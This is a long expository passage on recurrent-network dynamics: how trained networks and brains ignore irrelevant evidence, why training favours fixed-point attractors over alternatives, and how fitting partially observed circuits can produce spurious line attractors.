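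A selection vector can turn without helping to select the evidence. Suppose $s$ turns from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ while $i$ changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$. Then $\Delta s$ is $(0, 1)$ and $\bar{i}$ is $(0.5, 0)$, so the selection term is zero and the whole difference comes from the direct input change. One has to calculate the three terms to know what the turn contributes.

Real networks can mix the mechanisms. Pagan and colleagues express each term as a percentage of the total and plot every network as a point in a triangle, with one pure mechanism at each corner. The triangle covers all networks with parallel line attractors, and the scheme extends to lines that rotate between contexts, but not to the networks in the next section that solve the task by oscillating.

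### A thousand trained networks in one corner

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units on the task, each starting from different random weights. All learned it accurately and had a rough line attractor in each context. Most lie near the selection corner of the triangle.

They also constructed networks at other points in the triangle. Starting from a trained network, they wrote the three terms as functions of the weights that bring the evidence into the network. These weights don't affect fixed points found with the evidence off, so two networks that differ only in these weights have the same fixed points, eigenvalues and selection vectors, but can be at different points in the triangle. The constructed networks performed the task, and their average trajectories looked much like those of the monkeys and of the rats described below.

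All 1,000 trained networks had the same architecture and training procedure, which might be why they concentrated in one corner. Judging from these networks alone, there would seem to be only one solution. Architecture can exclude a corner. Pagan and colleagues note, for example, that a network whose recurrent weight matrix has rank one cannot use a selection change.

They also found that the 2013 analysis could not have detected an input change in its network. Each unit has an activation, the total input it receives, and a firing rate, an S-shaped function of that activation. Either can be used to describe the network's state, and Mante and colleagues used activations. A pulse adds the same amount to the activations in both contexts, so $\Delta i$ is zero and selection change has to account for the whole difference. Pagan and colleagues used firing rates instead. A pulse's effect on a unit's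 firing rate depends on the slope of the S-shaped function at that unit's activation. The cue can change that slope, so $\Delta i$ can be nonzero.

A small example shows how much this choice can matter. The first unit keeps its value and adds the second unit's rate to it. The second unit retains nothing and only passes on the evidence it receives. The cue sets the second unit's slope to 1 when the evidence is relevant and to 0 when it is not.

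The same network can be correctly described as showing a pure indirect input change or a pure selection change, depending on whether its state is expressed in rates or activations. In terms of rates, a pulse changes the state by $(0, 1)$ if it is relevant and by $(0, 0)$ if it is irrelevant, while the selection vector is $(1, 1)$ in both contexts, so only the indirect input changes. In terms of activations, the pulse changes the state by $(0, 1)$ in both contexts, but the selection vector changes from $(1, 1)$ when the pulse is relevant to $(1, 0)$ when it is irrelevant, because the second unit then passes nothing on.

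The product $s \cdot i$ is the same in both descriptions, and only its division into three terms differs. We can therefore say which mechanism a network uses only after choosing the variables. Firing rates are a sensible choice for comparisons with the brain, since experimenters record them and neurons mostly affect each other through them. The 1,000 trained networks are near the selection corner even when described by rates, so the 2013 conclusion about trained networks still holds after the correction.

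### The mixture in individual rats

The same study trained rats on a version of the task with sounds. A rat heard very short tones for 1.3 seconds, about 40 per second, each from the left or right and either low or high in pitch. In one context it had to turn to the side with more tones, and in the other it had to turn right if there were more high tones and left if there were more low ones. The tones came at random times that the experimenters knew exactly, so they could estimate the effect of a single tone.

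Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal regions in seven rats. Switching off one of these regions, the frontal orienting fields, impaired performance in three other animals. The choice axes in the two contexts were only 1.6 degrees apart on average, so the assumption of parallel lines seems reasonable.

For each rat and each feature, they estimated how far a tone moves the population's activity along the choice axis over the next 0.65 seconds, then subtracted the estimate for when the feature was irrelevant from the estimate for when it was relevant. The last column of the table above describes this difference. A flat difference points to direct input change, while a difference that grows from zero points to one of the other two mechanisms. In the constructed networks, the slope of the difference reliably indicated the share of direct input change.

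The slopes varied widely between rats, although all the rats performed well. A rat's slope for location also did not predict its slope for pitch. Some of this variation could be noise, because three of the seven rats contributed fewer than 100 neurons each.

The rats' choices provide an independent check. If the difference between relevant and irrelevant tones takes time to develop, tones just before the choice should have similar effects in both contexts, and earlier tones should have very different effects. If context instead changes the input directly, timing should not matter. Pagan and colleagues estimated how much the tones at each moment influenced the choices. To keep the two measures separate, they used tones from the first half of the sound for the neural slopes and tones from the second half for the behavioural slopes.

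The theory predicts that the two slopes have opposite signs, and they correlated at −0.73 across the 14 combinations of rat and feature. Unrelated noise in the two measures would not produce such a correlation, so at least part of the variation between animals is probably real. But 14 points is a small sample, and the correlation for each feature alone was only weakly significant ($P < 0.1$).

The neural slope cannot separate selection change from indirect input change, since both give the same differences in the table. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that recurrent dynamics too fast for their measurements to resolve could look like a direct input change. The rat data therefore show how quickly context takes effect along the choice axis, but not whether slow effects come from the inputs or from the recurrent dynamics.

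The monkey recordings leave the same question open. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, which Mante also co-authored, reports that linear models whose recurrent dynamics change with the context fit the recordings just as well as linear models whose inputs change slightly instead.

A slight change in the input between contexts can determine whether a pulse has a lasting effect, if the recurrent dynamics amplify the change. In a three-unit network with the line along $(1, 0, 0)$ and the selection vector $(1, 0, 10)$ in both contexts, a pulse of $(0, 5, 0.1)$ has a lasting effect of 1, and a pulse of $(0, 5, 0)$ has none. The two pulses differ by only 2 per cent of their length, so in a recording the input would look almost the same in both contexts, which is roughly what Mante and colleagues saw in monkey A.

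### An inhibitory circuit behind the selection vector

The analyses so far describe the dynamics. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) look for the connections that produce them. They fit a network's activity with a circuit of eight nodes: two for the contexts, four for the stimuli (left, right, red and green) and two for the choices. Each node stands for a pattern of activity across the whole network.

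If the columns of a matrix $Q$ contain these patterns, and $W$ and $w$ are the recurrent weights of the network and the small circuit, a good fit should give

$$Q^{\mathsf T} W Q \approx w$$

This is a real test because the fitting procedure uses the network's activity but not its weights. In the main example, a network of 50 units, the circuit captured 96 per cent of the variance in activity, and the weights on the two sides of the equation correlated at 0.89.

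In the fitted circuit, each stimulus node excites the matching choice node, and each context node inhibits the stimulus nodes of the other feature, so the motion cue suppresses the response to colour and vice versa. Researchers had built circuits like this by hand long before, but the monkey recordings had seemed to count against them, because the irrelevant feature appeared to be present at nearly full strength.

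Langdon and Engel tested the circuit by changing the network's weights. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^{\mathsf T}$ to $W$, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. As the small circuit had predicted, the network began to respond to colour on motion trials when they weakened the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes, and it chose right less often on colour trials when they weakened the excitation from "red" to the right-hand choice.

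This test is much more specific than adding random noise to the weights, as Sussillo and Barak did with their averaging network. A control that changes the weights by the same amount along unrelated patterns would make it even stronger, by showing how easily any change of that size makes the network respond to the irrelevant feature.

Langdon and Engel found the same kind of inhibition in 200 networks trained from different random weights. The circuits formed three clusters, which differed mainly in how symmetrically they treated the stimuli. In all these networks, rates could not be negative and each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, whereas Pagan and colleagues used tanh units without these restrictions. This kind of inhibition may therefore be less common in other types of networks.

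In the same networks, the selection vector also turns with the context, and Langdon and Engel call it a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The example of the switched-off second unit shows how both accounts can be true. If the cue inhibits a stimulus unit until it stops responding, the selection vector for activations turns, and the input's effect on firing rates disappears. The circuit account also identifies the connections that switch the unit off, so it predicts the effect of weakening them. The selection vector alone does not predict this, because different connections could make it turn the same way.

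The accounts are harder to tell apart in monkeys. Langdon and Engel fitted their circuit to the 2013 recordings and found directions along which activity related to the irrelevant feature was clearly suppressed. When they refitted the model without connections between its nodes, they found other directions with much less suppression. The monkeys' activity therefore contains both kinds of signal, and the choice of method determines which one an analyst sees.

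Langdon and Engel also tested which of two directions in a trained network's activity affects its output. The first is the direction a linear decoder uses to estimate motion, along which irrelevant motion looks as strong as relevant motion. Pushing the network's state along this direction had little effect on its choices. The second is the small circuit's motion direction, and an equally strong push along it shifted the choices. An analyst can therefore decode a feature from activity that the network does not use for its decision.

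Nobody has done this experiment in the monkeys. Langdon and Engel instead compared correct and wrong answers on trials where motion and colour pointed to different targets. In both monkeys, the irrelevant feature was less suppressed before wrong answers. This correlation is consistent with suppression preventing mistakes, but doesn't establish that it does. The fitted directions account for only 11 per cent of the variance in monkey A's recordings and 7 per cent in monkey F's.

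A weaker response to irrelevant evidence also does not show that the weakness is what keeps that evidence out of the decision. Pagan and colleagues point out that a smaller input can have a larger lasting effect. With the selection vector $(1, 1)$, a pulse of $(0, 1)$ has length 1 and a lasting effect of 1, while a pulse of $(2, -2)$ is almost three times as long and has no lasting effect. The weight changes resolve this objection for the trained network, but not for the monkeys.

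Direct stimulation could isolate a selection change in an animal. An experimenter would stimulate the same frontal neurons in both contexts and check that their firing rates initially change by the same amount. With $\Delta i$ equal to zero, any difference in the lasting effect would have to come from the recurrent dynamics. Finding no difference with one stimulation pattern would not rule out a selection change, because that pattern might be perpendicular to $\Delta s$. The experiment would therefore need several patterns, preferably including some that resemble the response to real evidence.

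## Different networks trained on the same task

Nearly all of Pagan and colleagues' 1,000 trained networks ignored irrelevant evidence by turning their selection vectors, although networks built by hand could do it in other ways. Trained networks may agree like this either because the task allows only one kind of solution or because training keeps finding the same one out of several. If the task allows only one, an attractor found in one network should also exist in any other system that performs the task, including a brain. If training is the reason, the attractor may reflect little more than how people train artificial networks.

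### Thousands of networks, one arrangement of fixed points

The best evidence for a common solution comes from the group behind the sentiment study. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, the sine-wave task, and a version of context-dependent integration in which the network outputs the running total of one of two noisy streams. The networks covered all 96 combinations of the sentiment study's four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

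They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method keeps the directions that account for about 95 per cent of each network's variance, finds linear transformations that maximise the correlation between two networks' responses to the same inputs, and averages the resulting correlations. On the flip-flop task, the states of every architecture roughly trace out the corners of a cube, but the SVCCA scores still grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. In some cases, trained and untrained networks of the same type resembled each other more than trained networks of different types did. A high score between a model and a brain region might therefore depend more on the model's architecture than on what it computes.

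The fixed points varied much less. For each flip-flop network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the state slightly off each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. The resulting probabilities of moving from each fixed point to every other were very similar across architectures. A representative network has eight stable points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, the same kinds of points that three separate tanh units would have. On the sine-wave task, each loop has a fixed point in its middle, as in Sussillo and Barak's network. The frequencies of the oscillating modes at these points differed slightly but systematically between architectures.

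Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded from the flip-flop comparison every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, because two tables of different sizes have no simple distance between them. The excluded networks made up less than 10 per cent of the population, but they were the most likely to have a different arrangement and so could have contradicted the result. Some of the agreement is also unsurprising, because any network that stores three bits at stable fixed points needs eight of them. The networks' use of stable fixed points is more informative than the number they have.

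The study varied the architecture much more than the training. Every network learned by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, using the learning-rate settings that had worked best for its type. The agreement among the networks therefore shows that the solution does not depend on the architecture, but it could still depend on the training.

### Training a network to avoid the usual solution

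In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan changed the training. They first trained 40 standard networks per task, each with 128 tanh units, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial recurrent weights. The tasks were the flip-flop, context-dependent integration and MemoryPro, in which the network receives an angle and outputs it after a delay. The standard networks learned the usual solutions: eight stable points for the flip-flop, a line of slow points in each context for context-dependent integration, and a ring of slow points for MemoryPro.

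Qian and Pehlevan then took one standard network as a reference and trained a new network on the same task with an added penalty. Let the rows of $Y$ hold the reference network's firing rates at every step of a batch of trials, and let $X$ hold the new network's rates on the same trials. The penalty is based on how well a linear map $M$ can predict $Y$ from $X$:

$$r^2(X, Y) = 1 - \min_M \frac{|XM - Y|^2}{|Y|^2}$$

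The similarity measure is 1 if some linear map turns the new network's activity into the reference network's, and 0 if no linear map does better than predicting zero everywhere. The new network's loss is its task error plus 0.05 times this measure (with a small correction for numerical stability).

Before computing the penalty, they remove the part of each network's activity that lies along its readout directions. Both networks have to produce the same outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of firing rates. The reference's activity along its readout directions is therefore predictable from any network that performs the task well, so a penalty that included it would reward mistakes. The flip-flop has three outputs, so the penalty applies to the remaining 125 of the 128 dimensions.

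The direction of prediction also matters. Suppose the reference's activity is a single signal, and the new network contains an exact copy of it plus an unrelated signal with ten times the amplitude. Predicting the new network from the reference accounts for only about 1 per cent of the new network's activity, so a penalty on that prediction would be close to zero even though the new network still contains the old solution. Predicting the reference from the new network works perfectly, which is why Qian and Pehlevan penalise prediction in that direction.

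They repeated the procedure once, penalising similarity to both earlier networks, and so obtained two alternative networks for each task. Searching for fixed points gave the following:

| Task | Standard networks | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | A line of slow points in each context | Unstable points with oscillating modes | Similar, but with much faster oscillations |
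| 3-bit flip-flop | Eight stable points, with saddles between them | Two groups of unstable points with oscillating modes; no point stabilises a memory | A point at each memory, none of them stable |
| Holding an angle | A ring of slow points | A line of unstable points with oscillating modes | A central group of unstable points, with oscillations |

The alternative networks do not store information by staying at or near these points. In the integration task, the first alternative's state oscillates instead of moving along the fixed points. The shape of its path, rather than the path's location in state space, distinguishes the two contexts. In the angle task, the direction that encodes the angle rotates during the delay. The search accepted points with $q$ up to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, so it probably would have found a line or ring of slow points if one existed.

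Qian and Pehlevan also compared the networks with Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023. DSA fits a linear model that predicts a network's activity from its recent activity, then measures how different two such models are after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. By this measure, the alternatives for the integration task differ from the standard networks far more than the standard networks differ from one another. DSA uses only recorded activity, so it could not distinguish the accumulator from the leaky unit in the first section, whose trajectories are identical. This matters less here because all the networks receive the same inputs.

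### Performance under unfamiliar conditions

An alternative network might still approximate the usual solution in a way these analyses miss. Qian and Pehlevan therefore tested the networks under conditions that were rare or absent in training. They varied the noise and trial length for the integration and flip-flop tasks, and the noise and memory load for the angle task. Memory load is the delay's share of the combined time for receiving and holding the angle, so at a load of 0.9 the network receives the angle for a tenth of that time and holds it for the rest.

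Under the training conditions, the standard networks usually did better than the alternatives. On the integration task, the second alternative did moderately better than the standard networks as a group when noise was high, and it also handled longer trials. On the flip-flop task, most networks performed almost identically, but the second alternative again did better when noise was high. The first alternative for the angle task did clearly better than the standard networks when noise and memory load were both high, but clearly worse when the load was low. The second alternative never did better than the standard networks on that task.

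Three of the six alternative networks outperformed the standard ones under some conditions. This is suggestive, but each alternative is a single network tested at many combinations of settings, so a few of the better results could be due to chance. Nor does different performance establish that the mechanisms differ, since two line attractors with different amounts of leak would also perform differently on long trials. The fixed points and the rotating code are more direct evidence that the alternatives use a different mechanism.

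### What the alternatives show about the standard networks

A network can perform these tasks without storing information at fixed points, so the tasks alone cannot explain why the standard networks all store it there. Training must be part of the explanation. The same reasoning applies to Pagan and colleagues' networks.

The strength of this conclusion depends on how much memory the tasks require. In this version of the flip-flop, a pulse arrives on each input every ten steps on average, and a trial lasts 100 steps. A unit without input keeps little more than a tenth of its activation over ten steps, so the network has to sustain its bits, but rarely for long. Gaps of several hundred steps would be a harder test for the alternatives, whose outputs already show small imperfections.

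The alternatives may also have attractors that a search for fixed points cannot find, such as stable oscillations. A network could store a bit by settling into one of two stable oscillations, or in the phase difference between two oscillations. The evidence therefore suggests that these tasks do not require stable fixed points, but they may still require some other kind of attractor.

The penalty did not rule out stable fixed points either. A network could store each of the three bits in its own self-exciting tanh unit, with each output reading one of these units and the other 125 units silent. All the activity would lie along the readout directions, so the penalty would be zero, yet the network would have eight stable fixed points. Training with the penalty did not find this solution. The alternatives therefore also depend on the training procedure, and they do not show how common oscillating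 solutions are among all the networks that could perform the task.

A network that has an attractor may still use it. A standard network, for example, may well hold the angle on its ring, even though another network holds it in a rotating pattern. Testing this requires intervening on the standard network itself, because a different network that performs the same task can't show whether the standard one uses its ring. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo intervened in this way on their toy GRU when they removed the modes that carried "not" and "extremely".

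### Why training tends to produce fixed points

In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) studied what they call dynamic collapse, the tendency of trained networks to end up with low-dimensional dynamics built from fixed points and similar structures. They trained 500 tanh networks to hold an angle, with initial recurrent weights ranging from zero to large enough to make the activity chaotic. The networks typically ended with a ring of fixed points, whatever the initial scale of the weights.

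Their explanation concerns how gradient descent can change a network. Write $\sigma(z)$ for the firing rates in state $z$, and $a(s)$ for the gradient of the error with respect to the state at time $s$ of some trial. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the recurrent weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_s a(s)\,\sigma(z(s))^{\mathsf T}$$

where the sum runs over all times and trials. In state $z$, this changes the network's velocity by

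$$\Delta W\,\sigma(z) = -\eta \sum_s a(s)\,\big[\sigma(z(s)) \cdot \sigma(z)\big]$$

The gradients $a(s)$ give the change that would reduce the error at each moment, but gradient descent cannot make these changes independently. Changing the dynamics at one state also changes them at every other state with similar firing rates. If the rates occupy only seven dimensions, the change in the weights has rank at most seven. In Hazelden and colleagues' networks, the step that converts gradients into changed dynamics had an effective rank of only about seven, even when the initial activity was chaotic. They conclude that the collapse results from the structure of the network and not only from the task.

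This may explain why trained networks use few dimensions, but it does not explain why they use fixed points, since a ring of fixed points and an oscillation both fit in a plane. Qian and Pehlevan's alternative networks also learned by gradient descent, so the same restriction applied to them, yet they learned to oscillate.

A preference for small weights can explain the fixed points more directly. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a linear network that receives a pulse and has to output its size after a delay. A single unit is enough to show the effect. Let the unit decay at rate 1 and excite itself with weight $\alpha$, let $b$ be its input weight, and let the delay be 3. The output is correct if

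$$b\,e^{-3(1-\alpha)} = 1$$

Without feedback ($\alpha = 0$), the input weight must be about 20 to make up for the decay, and the two squared weights add up to 403. With $\alpha = 1$, the unit keeps its value, so an input weight of 1 is enough and the sum is 2. Training that penalises squared weights therefore favours feedback that exactly cancels the decay, which gives a line of fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan show that this also holds for larger linear networks if the delay is at least as long as the unit's time constant.

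A memory held this way keeps the network active throughout the delay. When training penalised activity more than weights, the best networks stayed quiet for most of the delay and amplified the stored pulse just in time for the readout, through many chain-like connections. Networks of tanh units showed the same change. With a strong penalty on weights, they stored a binary stimulus at separate stable fixed points. When the penalty fell below a critical strength, these solutions disappeared, and the networks instead passed through a timed sequence of states.

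Low activity makes a network more sensitive to noise. In the linear network, let $x(t)$ be the state after a pulse of size 1, and let $p(t)$ measure how much a small push to the state at time $t$ would change the output at the end of a delay of length $\tau$. The state at any moment has to contain everything that will produce the correct output of 1, so $p(t) \cdot x(t) = 1$ throughout the delay. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

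$$\int_0^\tau |x|^2\,dt \;\int_0^\tau |p|^2\,dt \;\geq\; \tau^2$$

The first integral is the total activity during the delay, and the second is proportional to the variance that random noise adds to the output. A network with very little activity must therefore amplify noise strongly.

These results help interpret the two large populations. The 2019 study penalised large weights in all its networks, the 2025 study did so weakly in its standard networks, and neither penalised activity. Both studies therefore used conditions that favour persistent fixed points. The brain may not favour them, since activity uses energy. Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce one direction of the activity recorded from the motor cortex of mice during a memory task. Networks with an intermediate balance between the two penalties best predicted the activity after the training period. When the penalty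 on activity was too strong, the signal faded too quickly, and when the penalty on weights was too strong, it did not fade at all.

### Tasks on which ordinary training finds several solutions

In some tasks, even standard training doesn't lead to a single solution. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak found that networks with identical hyperparameters (such as size and learning rate) reached qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. The networks' outputs on the training inputs didn't reveal these differences, because they agreed. When the researchers reduced each network to simpler dynamics, the networks fell into a handful of classes, and they could partly predict a network's class from its activity during ordinary trials. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) list this paper and a study of solution degeneracy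 by Huang and colleagues (2025) among those that obtained distinct solutions by changing only basic settings such as the seed, the initial weights or the architecture. Qian and Pehlevan single out timing tasks as ones where standard solutions already vary.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* gives a detailed example of such variation. Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms named after bands of brain activity: theta (4 to 7 Hz), alpha (up to 13 Hz), beta (up to 29 Hz) and gamma (up to 50 Hz). A brief pulse selects the rhythm. The output is the units' average firing rate, and the loss depends only on how much of the output's power lies in the right band. Each unit also learns its own time constant.

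In one of the three mechanisms Yamaguti and Nakamura describe for changing the rhythm, a network uses different units for different rhythms, especially when it switches between theta and gamma. In another, it shifts the average activity of nearly all its units, which moves the state close to a different unstable fixed point. In the one network where they analysed such a shift, the fixed point for the beta rhythm had an unstable oscillating mode at 27.7 Hz, and the fixed point for gamma had one at 34.4 Hz. The network oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz when it ran freely from the two average states, so the linearisation roughly predicts the frequencies. With the weights held fixed, changing only the slopes of the units' activation functions from their beta values to their gamma values moved the predicted frequency from the beta band to the gamma band.

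The third mechanism is cancellation. Two units that oscillate with equal strength but in opposite phase average to zero. In one network, the units' alpha oscillations were on average twice as strong when the network produced beta as when it produced alpha, but they cancelled almost completely in the output. Of the 20 networks, 13 kept alpha oscillations in their individual units when switching to beta, and 7 suppressed them. The loss depends only on the average, so it could not favour either solution.

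Other features were the same in all or nearly all networks. In all 20, units with short time constants were more strongly connected to one another than units with long ones. Yamaguti and Nakamura also held units at their average rates, which stops them from oscillating but preserves their average effect on the other units. Doing this to the fastest tenth of the units eliminated the beta and gamma rhythms in the typical network. Doing it to the slowest tenth left 79 per cent of the beta power and 96 per cent of the gamma power. The fast units therefore matter for the high rhythms across the networks, but how a network gets rid of alpha varies. The fixed-point analysis covers a single network, chosen because its beta and gamma rhythms use much the same units, so it does not show how many others shift between fixed points in the same way.

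### Attraction before training

A feature that all trained networks share might also be present before training. For example, Hazelden and colleagues' networks with small initial weights settled to a single fixed point before they had learned anything. Showing that a network learned a fixed point therefore requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) makes this comparison for the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model extracts features from an image once, then updates the state of its 4,096 units for 50 steps, selecting which parts of the image to attend to at each step. It reads its answer from an accumulated record of how strongly pairs of units have been active together over the steps, rather than directly from the current state.

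Because this memory changes at every step, the update rule for the state changes too. Hannagan froze the memory and the recent history at a given step and applied the resulting unchanging rule repeatedly. The state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, taken from 256 images at various steps. In a separate test, 3,456 restarts from random states or from the states of other images all reached the same fixed point as the original state. The largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15. In normal operation, the fixed point moves at every step and the state follows one step behind.

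The untrained control model was also attracted to fixed points, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.05. Hannagan also tested a version with trained image processing and an untrained recurrent part, which received the same image features as in the trained model, and its median was 0.24. Attraction to a fixed point is therefore no evidence that this model learned a mechanism such as pursuing a moving attractor. The trained model's eigenvalue is also far too small for memory, since a magnitude of 0.15 gives a time constant of about half a step. The model can use information from early steps in its answer because the separate memory accumulates it.

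Training can determine where the fixed points lie even if the untrained network shows this kind of attraction too. A simple classifier trained on the fixed points after the first step identified an image's class, out of 50, 82 per cent of the time. However, using only the average of the image features gave 75 per cent, so much of this information may come from the trained image processing. Repeating the test with the untrained recurrent part would show how much the learned recurrence adds.

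What training did change was how far the model stretches some displacements before they decay. This can happen when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular to one another, in which case the Jacobian is called non-normal. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalue above 0.1, yet it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(3, 0.1)$, about three times as long, before the next step shrinks it to $(0.6, 0.01)$. Hannagan divided the largest stretch in one step by the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue. This ratio was about 7 with the untrained recurrent part and about 23 in the trained model. Two smaller models, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, also became more non-normal, but their typical fixed points did not stretch any displacement.

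The function of this stretching is unknown. Hannagan tested whether it produces the waves of activity that travel across the units, since a strongly non-normal network contains a hidden feedforward chain that could pass activity along. The correlation between the units' order in that chain and the times at which they were most active was −0.08, so the chain does not explain the waves.

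## When a fitted network has an attractor that the recorded circuit lacks

The networks in the previous sections learned a task, and the researchers who trained them could read their weights. Neuroscientists also train networks to reproduce recorded brain activity, then search the fitted network for fixed points and treat the result as a hypothesis about the brain. Several recent studies have proposed line attractors in animals on this basis.

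This inference is weaker because the search analyzes the fitted network's update rule, which may differ from the circuit's. Experimenters usually record a small fraction of a circuit's neurons and rarely know all its inputs. Unrecorded neurons cause much the same problem as the unknown inputs discussed in the first section, because the rest of the circuit acts as another unknown input to the recorded neurons.

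### A memory without an attractor

A circuit can hold a memory without any attractor that stores it. Take four units in a chain. At each step, unit 1 takes the value of the input, and each of the others takes the previous value of the unit before it. The readout is the sum of all four. A pulse of 1 into unit 1 then gives the outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The recurrent Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

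The fourth power of the network's weight matrix is zero, so every eigenvalue is zero, and without input the only fixed point is silence. The network's output still persists for four steps, although from the eigenvalues alone one would expect it to vanish at once.

The formula that splits a network's response into separate modes does not apply here, because it needs four independent eigenvectors and this matrix has only one. The chain is an extreme case of the non-normal dynamics in the previous section. Activity passes from one pattern to another before it disappears, whereas in a normal network each mode decays on its own. Goldman (2009) and Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) developed this idea into an account of memory. A chain can hold a memory only for a time proportional to its length, but it tolerates small errors in the weights much better than a line attractor does.

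A recording from this chain would give the mechanism away, because the units become active one after another. But the links of a chain can also be patterns across all the units. Suppose the pulse sets all four units to 0.5 and the activity then passes through three more patterns:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
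| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four patterns are perpendicular to one another, so this is the same chain in different coordinates, and its eigenvalues are still all zero. But unit 1 now holds a steady value for four steps. If someone recorded only unit 1 and stopped after step 4, the best one-unit model would be a unit that excites itself with weight 1, which is a perfect line attractor. If the recording included step 5, a least-squares fit would give a weight of 0.75. For a similar chain of $N$ patterns, the weight would be $1 - 1/N$, so longer chains look more like line attractors.

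### Two integrators, one diagnosis

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard fitting methods make this mistake. (Two of the four researchers, Qian and Pehlevan, also trained the oscillating alternatives in the previous section.) They built two linear networks, each with 500 units, that add up an input signal over time. In these continuous-time networks, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the weight matrix lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as long as the activity of an isolated unit, so an eigenvalue of 1 means perfect memory and an eigenvalue of 0 means no more memory than a single unit has.

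One network is an approximate line attractor, with one eigenvalue of 0.999 and the other 499 at 0.2. The other network is a hidden chain of 500 patterns, and all its eigenvalues are zero. Each pattern in the chain also connects to the last one, which keeps the activity approximately low-dimensional, as in the line attractor.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of each network's units and fitted the recordings with a linear model that had five internal variables and received the true input signal. The model matched the recorded activity very well in both cases.

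They then compared the time constants of each model's two slowest modes, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, using the score $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$. The score came from Nair and colleagues, who proposed a line attractor for aggression in the hypothalamus in 2023 and took values above 1 to indicate an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. This diagnosis is wrong for the chain, which has no slow mode of this kind, and right for the line attractor, although the fitted time constant is too short.

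A model with five variables cannot contain a chain of 500 links, so it can produce a long memory only through a large eigenvalue. Analysts commonly use the smallest number of variables that accounts for a set share of the variance, which makes this error more likely. For these two networks, that number would be at most two.

### How missing neurons come to look like slow dynamics

To obtain an exact result, Qian and colleagues replaced the input signal with independent noise into every unit, and gave the fitted network one unit for each recorded unit. Let the circuit have weights $B$ and activity $z$, and measure time in units of a single unit's time constant:

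$$\dot{z} = -z + Bz + \text{noise}$$

Write $S$ for the covariance matrix of the circuit's activity and $P$ for the matrix that picks out the recorded units. With unlimited data and no regularisation, the fitted weights are

$$\hat{A} = P B S P^{\mathsf T}\,(P S P^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

If the experimenter records every unit, $P$ is the identity and $\hat{A}$ equals $B$, so the fit recovers the circuit exactly.

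With a single recorded unit, the formula is simple enough to show what goes wrong. The fitted network is then one unit with a self-connection $\hat{a} = (BS)_{11}/V$, where $V$ is the recorded unit's variance. This variance stays constant over time, so decay, input from the circuit and noise must balance:

$$-V + (BS)_{11} + \sigma^2 = 0$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance the unit would have if the noise were its only input. It follows that $\hat{a} = 1 - \sigma^2/V$, and the fitted time constant is

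$$\frac{1}{1-\hat{a}} = \frac{V}{\sigma^2}$$

The fit therefore treats any amplification of the unit's activity by the rest of the circuit as slowness. In a normal network this does little harm, because only slow modes amplify noise, and $V/\sigma^2$ is a weighted average of the true time constants. In a chain, each unit receives noise of its own and also passes on what it got from the unit before, so the variance grows along the chain although every unit is fast. The last unit of a chain gives these results:

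| Units in the chain | Fitted self-connection | Fitted time constant | True eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | all 0 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5 | all 0 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3 | all 0 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25.2 | all 0 |

In their conference slides, Qian and colleagues call this false self-connection a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a neuron's synapse onto itself). By comparison, in a symmetric network of 500 units with one eigenvalue of 0.999 and the rest at 0.2, a typical unit would give a fitted time constant of only about 3.2, because the slow mode makes up so little of any one unit's activity. Judged by a fit to a single unit, the chain therefore looks more like a line attractor than a real line attractor does.

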